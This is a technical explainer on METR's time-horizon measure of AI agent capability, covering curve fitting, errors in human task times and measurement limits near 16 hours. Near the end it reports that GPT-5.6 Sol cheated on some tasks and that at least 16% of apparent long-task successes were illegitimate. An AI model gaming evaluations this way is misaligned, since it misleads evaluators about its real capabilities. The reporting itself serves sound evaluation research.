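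### How the slope moves the time horizon

A logistic success curve becomes a straight line when you plot the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of human time. The time horizon is where the line reaches even odds. Suppose the results pin down an agent's success rate on four-hour tasks but leave the slope β in doubt. The time horizon is then

h = 4 hours × (odds of success at four hours)^(1/β)

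which gives these values:

| Success rate on four-hour tasks | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 66% | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 16 hours | 23 hours | 40 hours |

If an agent passes half of its four-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is four hours whatever the slope of the fitted curve. If it passes 80% of them, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.6 raises the time horizon from 16 hours to 40, which is longer than any task in the suite.

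A logistic curve has one slope parameter for all task lengths, so results on tasks that take people seconds or minutes help determine the length, in hours, at which the curve reaches 50%.

### Failures on very easy tasks

In the March 2026 note on modelling assumptions for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry measured how results on short tasks affect the estimated time horizon. He counted every Opus 4.6 run at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

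These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9. The new, steeper curve crosses the old one at around five hours, so it gives the model a better chance of success on tasks shorter than that and a worse chance on longer ones. At 100 hours, the estimated chance of success drops from 22% to about 10%, although Barry had not changed the result of any long task.

Failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve because logistic regression heavily penalises failures where the curve predicts success. Each failure adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss that the fit minimises, where p is the chance of success that the curve gives for that task. A failure adds 0.7 at even odds and 6.9, ten times as much, where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success. Logistic curves approach certainty quickly as tasks get shorter, and the steeper curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will fail only about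 three in a thousand attempts at one-minute tasks. The model actually fails about 2% of its attempts at tasks under four minutes. The fit minimises its total loss by flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Tasks of more than 30 hours would hold the other end in place, but there are none.

Among the models Barry checked, this change substantially reduced only Opus 4.6's time horizon. Leaving out the single-step SWAA tasks changed the results by less than 10%, which suggests that most of the flattening comes from failures on somewhat longer tasks, up to 15 minutes.

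### The regularization mistake

The penalty that METR removed from its curve fitting in March 2026 had flattened the curves further. Regularization is a common precaution in statistics, in which the fit pays a penalty for large parameter values so that it does not chase noise. METR's code looked for the values of h and β that maximised

10 · L − β²

where L is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve matches the results. The second term pulls the slope toward zero. That is a strange place to pull it, since a slope of zero would mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones.

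The direction of the error depended on the model. When a fitted line flattens, it pivots around the lengths where most of the tasks are. A strong model passes most tasks of those lengths, so its 50% point lies to the right of the pivot and moves toward longer tasks, while a weak model's lies to the left and moves toward shorter ones. The penalty therefore tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which slightly exaggerated the growth between them. The correction generally raised 80% time horizons, most of all for earlier models. METR left the term in its code but changed the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

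### Other curves for the same results

Correcting a coding error does not settle which curve is right, so Barry refitted the data with eleven alternatives.

One approach keeps the logistic curve but gives all models the same slope. Barry arrived at this by pulling each model's slope toward the average slope instead of toward zero. The harder the pull, the better the curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and an infinitely strong pull makes all the slopes equal.

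Another multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995. With this "reliability ceiling", the predicted failure rate is never below one in 200, a rate Barry borrowed loosely from research on how often people fail at trivial tasks. A variant of it also drops the assumption that an agent's runs at one task are independent, and gives those runs a shared chance of success that can differ from the curve's prediction.

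Other alternatives replace the logistic function itself. The Cauchy function, ½ + arctan(x)/π, approaches certainty far more slowly. It predicts one failure in 22 at the value of x where the logistic function predicts one in a thousand. Barry also tried the Weibull curve, from the study of survival times. Two more fits, one logistic and one Cauchy, minimise the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, which limits the penalty for a surprising failure.

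The last four assume very little about the curve's shape. The simplest averages the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. The other three fit flexible curves to the results, and two of those curves can only go down as tasks get longer.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the time horizon and about 2 in the 80% time horizon. Most of them move the estimates the same way, lowering the time horizon by up to 35% and raising the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. Barry also gives results for several curves after an adjustment for noise in the human times, together with the percentage change that the adjustment made. Undoing the adjustment gives approximate figures for Opus 4.6 on four of the curves:

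| Curve | Time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 1 hr 10 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hr 17 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hr 8 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hr 36 min |

Barry used cross-validation, which tests a curve on results left out of the fit, to see which curve fits best. For each model and task family, Barry fitted each curve without that model's runs on that family, then compared the curve's predictions with those runs. Leaving out the whole family keeps the model's results on closely related tasks from making the test too easy.

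The shared slope had the smallest error on both of Barry's measures, though the Weibull curve, one of the flexible curves and most of the other logistic fits did nearly as well. With natural logarithms, the shared slope is about 0.84, close to the 2025 average of 0.87 (which METR reported as 0.6 per doubling). On the same natural-log scale, the slope for Opus 4.6 is only 0.6. This gentler slope is probably due in part to chance in a few results, and the published estimate of 12 hours is probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

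Cross-validation can't establish more than that, because most of the held-out tasks are short and none takes more than 30 hours. A curve can score best just by predicting five-minute tasks well. A shared slope would also be wrong for a model whose success rate falls more gradually with task length than its predecessors' did.

A spread of 1.5 is small compared with an interval whose ends differ by a factor of twelve, and the reasonable alternatives generally stay inside that interval. But the interval does not include this source of error, which tends to shift estimates for the strongest models in one direction.

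A logistic curve that slopes downward always reaches 50% somewhere, whether or not any task is long enough to confirm it. By contrast, when Barry added random noise to the human times and refitted one of Barry's flexible curves for Opus 4.6, the curve sometimes stayed above 50%, so it gave no time horizon.

### A shared curve that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian carried the idea of sharing information between models further. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, starting from the shared-slope curve. It beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures, which supports Barry's finding. They then let the curve bend:

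log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

Here α is the ability of a particular AI, while β and f are the same for every AI. The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

Barry had also tried splines, fitting a separate one to each model, and they did no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think the problem was fitting them separately, because no single model has enough results to determine a flexible shape. The results of 26 models together are enough, at least over the range the tasks cover.

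Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value that f assigns to the task's length, and lets tasks in the same family share part of that variation. It gives less weight to agents and tasks with many repeated runs, because an agent's runs at the same task usually have the same result.

To test the curves, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which directly concern the 50% and 80% time horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave 12 measures. Both versions of the bending curve beat the shared-slope curve on all 12.

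Much of the improvement comes from AIs with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because a straight line has the wrong slope for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the straight and bending curves nearly coincide. Better statistics therefore improve the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era but do little for those near the ceiling, where the problem is a lack of data.

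The flat stretch does, however, give an idea of how wrong an extrapolation can be. If METR's tasks had stopped at two minutes and a model had passed half of the two-minute tasks, a straight line with a slope of 0.84 would have given it a 9% chance of passing a 30-minute task. The true chance would have been 50% if difficulty did not rise between those lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the same thing could happen past 30 hours. They see no reason to expect newly built, longer tasks to continue the roughly straight line, which might turn unusually flat or steep. On a flat stretch, a small gain in ability would multiply the time horizon, while on a steep one, a large gain would barely increase it. They add that checking the fit of a straight-line model would not reveal the bend, even once the longer tasks exist.

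There are arguments for the curve bending in either direction. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR observes that people can split up a month-long project much more easily than a one-hour task. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, and difficulty would level off. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument for a steep fall in success rates is that a longer task has more chances to go wrong.

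### Survival curves

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned that second thought into a formula. Suppose a task is a long series of steps and an agent has to get every one right. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of human time, success decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon h is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In survival analysis terms, the agent has a constant hazard rate.

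Ord judged that the one-parameter constant-hazard curve fitted METR's original results about as well as the two-parameter logistic curve, but did not run a formal comparison. The constant-hazard curve implies an 80% time horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For Opus 4.6 it is about 0.1, much further from 0.32.

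People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern even in 2025. METR's baseliners had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but also that the data mix people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve,

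p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Ord did not put much weight on the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord did find it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The models' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. On this reading, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

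For long tasks the choice between these curves matters a great deal. The table shows an agent with a 12-hour time horizon on each of them, using a slope of 0.6 for the logistic curve and a κ of 0.6 for the Weibull:

| Human time | Logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 30% | 18% |
| 120 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |

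Depending on the curve, the agent's predicted success rate on tasks that take three weeks of full-time work is one in five, one in 16 or one in a thousand. The suite can help rule out the constant-hazard curve, but it has little power to distinguish the other two. They predict success rates of 37% and 30% at 30 hours, and telling those apart by the two-standard-error rule would take about 180 independent tasks of that length.

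Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems a more plausible account of how agents fail. The curves also differ for short tasks, where the Weibull gives a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR does not report 99% time horizons, partly because they would be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks.

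### Differences between tasks of the same length

If agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task (a falling hazard), their success rate should fall only gradually beyond 30 hours, which would be a reason to trust a gentle extrapolation. But a gently falling curve can also come from averaging over tasks that differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half of all tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours for a given agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. The agent's risk of failure stays constant within each task. Its average success rate is 74% at 2 hours, 45% at 10 hours and 25% at 50 hours. Success falls by less than half between 10 and 50 hours, though the tasks become five times as long, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 10 hours and almost all its remaining successes are on easy ones. This can make the agent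 seem less likely to fail the longer it works on a task.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimated a separate difficulty for each of METR's tasks and found that tasks of equal length varied widely. An 80% time horizon can therefore mean either the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of randomly selected tasks of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes on the first definition and less than one minute on the second, compared with METR's published 15 minutes.

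Moss first thought METR's figure was the average-difficulty kind. Thomas Kwa and Barry replied that it is closer to the random-selection kind, because METR's fit uses the results of all the tasks at each length, so the variety among them flattens the slope. Moss agreed that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition. Barry had independently built a similar model, which gave 80% time horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were many times shorter. Barry suspected that Moss's method had treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

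The two definitions agree at 50%, so this dispute has little effect on the time horizon itself. It affects what the curve implies about tasks longer than the time horizon, where variety among tasks raises the agent's success rate. An agent may pass a third of 30-hour tasks because a third of them happen to suit it. Its success rate on 100-hour tasks would then depend on how varied those tasks are, and we cannot learn that from results on the existing tasks.

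Zhao proved in November 2026 how little a success curve reveals about what happens inside a task. Whenever the slope β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. The case β = 1 takes one line. If the hazard rates of different tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is

∫ e^(−λt) · h · e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t)

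with the integral running over all rates λ from zero up. This is METR's formula with a slope of 1. Zhao also shows that a mixture of tasks whose hazard rises can produce the same curve, as can one whose hazard falls within certain limits. The quick check is whether the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one or less, as it is for Opus 4.6. More tasks of the same kind would measure the curve better without removing the ambiguity.

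Ord had raised the possibility of such mixing in a 2025 footnote. Zhao's proof means that Hamilton's values of κ below 1, however precise, do not show that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works.

Repeated runs at the same task provide some of the missing information. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs at a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises within tasks, it equals the chance that a single run succeeds at a task less than twice as long. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models in TH1.1, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

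Even the repeated runs depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains, eight times each in a 24-step version and eight times each in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. The longer version also lowered accuracy on the shared steps in three further experiments, one of them on a second model. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

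Chains of arithmetic differ greatly from debugging software, and Zhao does not claim that METR's tasks behave the same way. But if long software tasks also involve more material to read and track, they could be harder from the first step, and success beyond 30 hours could fall faster than the curve suggests. METR's results can't be used to test this because each task exists at only one length. Zhao recommends building new suites with tasks that share the same opening steps but differ in length, and recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

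## Errors in the human times of the longest tasks

METR has timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and relies on estimates for the other 26, or 84%. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times in the whole suite at 29%, or about 66 tasks, so METR relies on estimates for only about a fifth of the shorter tasks. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, gave these "guesstimated" times as one reason not to take the 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

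The five tasks counted as having measured human times may be the five RE-Bench problems in TH1.1, whose human time METR fixed at eight hours in advance. METR does not name the five tasks, but the number matches. If they are the RE-Bench problems, METR has no measured time for any HCAST task of eight hours or more. Kwa and colleagues also note that the RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that agents have to match. That would make the problems harder for agents than tasks that take an unaided human eight hours.

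### How METR estimates a time

METR estimates a task's human time, rather than measuring it, when it asked nobody to attempt the task, no baseliner chose to, or everyone who tried failed. All three are more likely for long tasks. Pay was capped at eight hours per attempt, so baseliners had little reason to start a task that might take twelve, and those who did start could often earn more by moving on to an easier one.

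When a task has no baseline, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes after consulting an expert. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so their runs do not count as baselines, but the researcher can still use their times as a guide. The researcher can also look at similar tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, but for a ten-hour task, most of those will be much shorter.

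### How large the errors are

Alexander Barry measured the errors in both kinds of human time in the March 2026 note for METR. For the baselines, Barry assumed that each successful attempt takes the task's true human time multiplied by a random factor. By comparing people who had completed the same task, Barry found that the logarithm of this factor had a standard deviation of 0.78. About 80% of single attempts therefore fall within a factor of 2.7 (e^(1.28 × 0.78)) of the true time. Barry rounds this factor to 3.

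Barry checked METR's estimates on tasks for which METR later obtained successful baselines. For these tasks, the standard deviation was 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of about 4. If a task truly takes 16 hours, METR's estimate has an 80% chance of falling between 4 and 64 hours.

Repeated baselines are much more accurate because the standard deviation falls to 0.78/√n with n successful attempts. Two successes reduce the factor from 2.7 to 2.0, and four reduce it to 1.6. But the LessWrong post *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks could easily cost a million dollars.

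Barry could check estimates only on tasks that someone had later finished under timed conditions, and very few of those are long. The factor of 4 for a 16-hour task therefore comes from shorter tasks.

### Why the longest labels tend to be too long

Errors that are equally likely in both directions mostly cancel in the middle of a suite, but not at its end. Suppose a suite has 120 tasks, of which 40 truly take 4 hours, 40 take 8 hours and 40 take 16 hours. In each group, METR labels half the tasks correctly, gives a quarter of them double their true time and gives the last quarter half. An agent with a true time horizon of 16 hours passes 85% of the 4-hour tasks, 70% of the 8-hour tasks and 50% of the 16-hour tasks. Sorted by label, the results look like this:

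| Labelled time | Truly 4 hours | Truly 8 hours | Truly 16 hours | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 10 | 20 | 10 | 69% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 10 | 20 | 57% |
| 32 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% |

Of the tasks labelled 8 hours, ten actually take less time and ten take more. Of those labelled 16 hours, ten take less and none take more. All ten labels of 32 hours are too high, because the suite has no tasks that really take 32 hours. The agent passes half of these ten tasks, and a logistic curve fitted to the labels gives it a time horizon of about 26 hours instead of 16.

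The fitted curve is also too flat, because each label covers a mix of easier and harder tasks. The flatness lowers the 80% time horizon from a little over five hours to about three and a half.

A real suite does not stop so abruptly, but wherever tasks become scarcer with length, labelling errors move more shorter tasks up into a given range than longer tasks down into it. TH1.1 has 26 tasks labelled between 8 and 16 hours and only five above that, and Barry thinks the labels on most of its longest tasks are probably too long. This matters little for a model with a time horizon of an hour, because the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of that length. But the tasks that determine the strongest models' time horizons are the ones whose labels are most likely to be too long.

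### Capping the long tasks

The simpler of Barry's two corrections treats every task labelled longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Barry chose eight hours because several tasks probably do take at least that long. The cap lowers the time horizons of recent models by 10–15% and has less effect on older models and on 80% time horizons.

Most of the long tasks have labels under 16 hours, so the eight-hour cap cuts those labels by less than half. The cap also doesn't correct errors in shorter labels, such as a two-hour task labelled as six hours. However, a few wildly exaggerated labels cannot explain the high estimates, because some models still have time horizons above eight hours after the cap. This means that their fitted curves are still above 50% at the length now assigned to all the longest tasks.

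### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Barry's other correction is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Unable to remove the errors from METR's human times, Barry added more errors of the same kind and measured how the time horizons changed.

The amount of added noise is λ, measured relative to the noise that Barry thinks the data already contain. For each value of λ, Barry multiplied every human time by a random factor whose logarithm had a variance of λ · 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines, or λ · 1.05² for a task with an estimated time. The single-step SWAA tasks stayed as they were. Barry made 200 altered copies of the data at each level, fitted the success curve to each copy, and then described how the time horizon grew with the noise by a simple formula:

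h(λ) = h(0) · e^(kλ)

Here h(0) is the time horizon from the unaltered data and k is a constant estimated from the simulations. The total noise variance is proportional to 1 + λ, so it would be zero at λ = −1. Setting λ to −1 gives the corrected time horizon, h(0) · e^(−k).

For Opus 4.6 with METR's usual curve, the correction lowers the time horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The same k implies that doubling the noise would raise the 12-hour estimate to about 19 hours on average. But when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

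METR's actual errors are a single draw of this kind. They may have had little effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6, or they may have multiplied it by 2.5, which would call for a 60% cut. Barry roughly concludes that estimates made with METR's curve should be reduced by 25–40%, though anything from 0 to 60% is still possible. The calculation also assumes that the formula holds between λ = 0 and λ = −1, where no simulation can be run to check it.

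The correction did not substantially change the time horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it raised 80% time horizons fairly consistently. Barry suggests an increase of perhaps 20%, again with a wide range, from 0 to 50%.

Barry repeated the exercise for Opus 4.6 with other success curves and with METR's private tasks alone. The uncorrected figures below are approximate:

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, corrected |
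|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The shared-slope estimate falls by only 6%, while the other three fall by more than a third and end up close to it. Noise in the human times therefore seems to raise the estimate for Opus 4.6 mainly by flattening that model's own curve, and a shared slope prevents much of this. Taking 30% off the published figure for the shape of the curve and another 36% for the noise would be double counting.

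All four curves depend on the same assumptions about the noise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With private tasks alone, the corrected estimates are close to 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's published interval.

### What failed attempts would add

SIMEX deals only with random errors, which are as likely to make a task look too long as too short. METR introduces a systematic error by ignoring failed attempts, which makes tasks, probably long ones most of all, look shorter than they are.

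The usual remedy is survival analysis, which treats an attempt that failed after eight hours as evidence that the person would have needed more than eight. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, and a third runs out of time after eight. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 3.9 hours. If attempts vary as much as Barry found, survival analysis gives a best estimate of 5.9 hours, about 50% longer.

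The correction depends on when and why people stop. If the third person had quit after half an hour, the estimate would barely change, since almost everyone needs longer than that for such a task. Survival analysis also assumes that people who stop would otherwise have taken about as long as anyone else still working. But someone who quits for lack of expertise might have needed weeks, and someone called away to a meeting might have been nearly done. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa agreed that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths.

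ErnestScribbler got a 28–47% increase in time horizons by counting failed attempts. On paper, that would cancel much of Barry's 36% reduction for Opus 4.6, leaving its time horizon 6–18% below the original estimate.

However, the two corrections can't simply be multiplied. Failed attempts can directly correct a task's human time only if people attempted the task, and METR has no usable timings for most of the long tasks. The bias may still affect those tasks' times indirectly, because METR's researchers partly base their estimates on similar tasks with successful baselines. Barry's check of the estimates would not reveal this, because it treats the successful baseline times as correct.

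Random errors in the human times widened ErnestScribbler's confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error would matter more. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, time horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss warns that the reanalysis treats human times as known because the raw data were unavailable, which makes its intervals too narrow.

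### Errors that grow with task length

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's time horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Random errors also have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, and their forecast of when models would reach a one-month time horizon hardly changed. ErnestScribbler's doubling times were similarly stable.

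An error that grows with task length distorts the trend, but only modestly over the full history. The measured time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a little over 13 doublings. If the human times recorded for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, the true number of doublings would be a little over 12, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than measured.

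The same error is serious over a single year. Kwa credits this point to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, who observed that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR has systematically over- or underestimated how long these tasks take humans, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

In the TH1.1 estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 113 days, far faster than the long-run seven months. If overestimated human times had doubled the figure for Opus 4.5 without affecting the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the true doubling time would be about 193 days, and most of the acceleration would disappear. If underestimated human times had instead halved the Opus 4.5 figure, the true doubling time would be about 80 days.

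Kwa and colleagues had already seen an error of this kind in another benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source software projects, with human times estimated by annotators. Their method gave a doubling time of around 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They found that the annotators had underestimated the times METR's baseliners took, and by more on the easiest issues than on harder ones. This made the weaker models' time horizons too short and the growth from one model to the next too fast. Part of the gap may come from a difference in definition, because the annotators were estimating times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.

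METR's measured task times are distorted in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so it makes time horizons seem to grow more slowly.

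ErnestScribbler names another bias that could change the doubling time but cannot be tested with the public data. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, who would finish them sooner than the baseliners who did the easy tasks would have. The hard tasks would then look too short, and progress on them would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

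## What is reported when a model reaches the ceiling

In March 2026, METR had limited time to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. On May 8, METR announced that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". The 95% interval around this estimate runs from 8.5 hours up to 55. METR does not give precise figures above 16 hours. No earlier estimate had exceeded that length, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

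### The 16-hour limit

METR explained that only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which makes measurements in that range unstable. It said the Mythos result was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. On the same day, METR added a notice to its web page of estimates: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The data file behind that page does contain an exact estimate, 17.4 hours, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists alongside estimates for other models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, quotes the figure with a warning that it lies outside METR's reliable range.

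"At least 16 hours" means that METR's estimate for Mythos came out above 16 hours, but METR did not consider the estimate reliable enough to show how far above. It is not a lower bound on what Mythos can do. The confidence interval starts at 8.5 hours, so the results are compatible with a true time horizon well below 16 hours.

The limit also applies to the estimate regardless of its precision. Claude Opus 4.6 gets an exact figure of 12.0 hours, although its interval in the current data file runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a factor of 11. The interval for Mythos spans a factor of only 6.5, and its upper end is lower than that of Opus 4.6, the weaker model. Mythos probably has the narrower interval because its success curve is steeper, with a slope of about 0.8 (using natural logarithms) compared with 0.6 for Opus 4.6. With a steeper curve, the task length at which the success rate is 50% can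 be estimated more precisely.

The measurements had become poor before any model passed 16 hours. In March, when Opus 4.6 had the longest published time horizon, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in that range.

METR said that TH1.1 could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose all 31 long tasks take ten hours and every model has a slope of 0.8. Mythos, at 17.4 hours, would pass about 19 of them, and a model with a time horizon of 200 hours would pass about 28. That difference is three times its standard error if the tasks are independent. But a model with a time horizon of 400 hours would pass only one more task than the 200-hour model, so METR could tell that both were far ahead of Mythos but not which of them was better.

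METR's page has no estimates after May 8. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate once a model is public and it can stand behind the figure. Nguyen and Fithian say the chart ended with Mythos. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since measured newer models on new tasks.

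In a separate report in June, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks, and said that none of them was robust. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Cheating can distort an estimate at any length, but it distorts estimates more near the ceiling, where they depend on a few failures on long tasks. Cheating is also common on these long tasks. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR reviewed apparent successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate.

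### The top of the chart

About four weeks before METR added its notice, a LessWrong post accused it of hiding the uncertainty on its chart. The vertical axis ended below the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.6, so readers could not see how far the error bar extended upward. The post asked whether Opus 4.6 might be a year ahead of METR's trend line. The data could not rule that out, since going from 12 hours to the upper limit of 66 hours is about two and a half doublings, or roughly ten months at the recent pace.

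Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher, replied that the post's description of the intervals as "egregious" was too strong, since the differences between models are generally significant. Chan did not defend the cropped axis, and thought the real fix was probably to present the uncertainty better.

The post was right that the axis should show the whole interval, because readers need it to see how long the time horizon of Opus 4.6 might be. Chan's point is about a different question, whether Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5. METR could address both questions by extending the axis and publishing an interval for the ratio between successive models' time horizons.

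The notice about measurements above 16 hours addresses only part of the complaint, because it covers Mythos but not Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below 16 hours, but its interval extends far above that.

### Falling back on the 80% time horizon

METR's other published measure, the 80% time horizon, is 3.1 hours for Mythos, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The whole interval is inside the range of lengths that TH1.1 covers. This table uses the figures from METR's data file that Metavert reproduces, and shows the width of each interval as its upper limit divided by its lower limit:

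| Model | Time horizon | Width of interval | 80% time horizon | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 3.9 | 49 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 4.1 | 54 min | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 4.1 | 66 min | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.0 | 90 min | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 11.4 | 70 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 6.5 | 3.1 hours | 4.2 |

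The 80% figure is a useful fallback for Opus 4.6 and Mythos, where one is needed, because it is considerably more precise than the 50% figure. It is no more precise for the four models with time horizons under seven hours.

Mythos has a larger lead at the 80% time horizon than at the 50% one. Its 80% time horizon is more than twice that of the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6, compared with only 1.45 times Opus 4.6's at 50%. The intervals around the 80% estimates for Mythos and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlap between 1.6 and 2.65 hours, but errors common to both estimates mean the overlap casts less doubt on Mythos's lead than it appears to.

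In its Frontier Risk Report, METR judged that AI companies' best internal models probably had a time horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% time horizon of three to four hours. Only the 80% figure gives a usable range, because the other has no upper bound.

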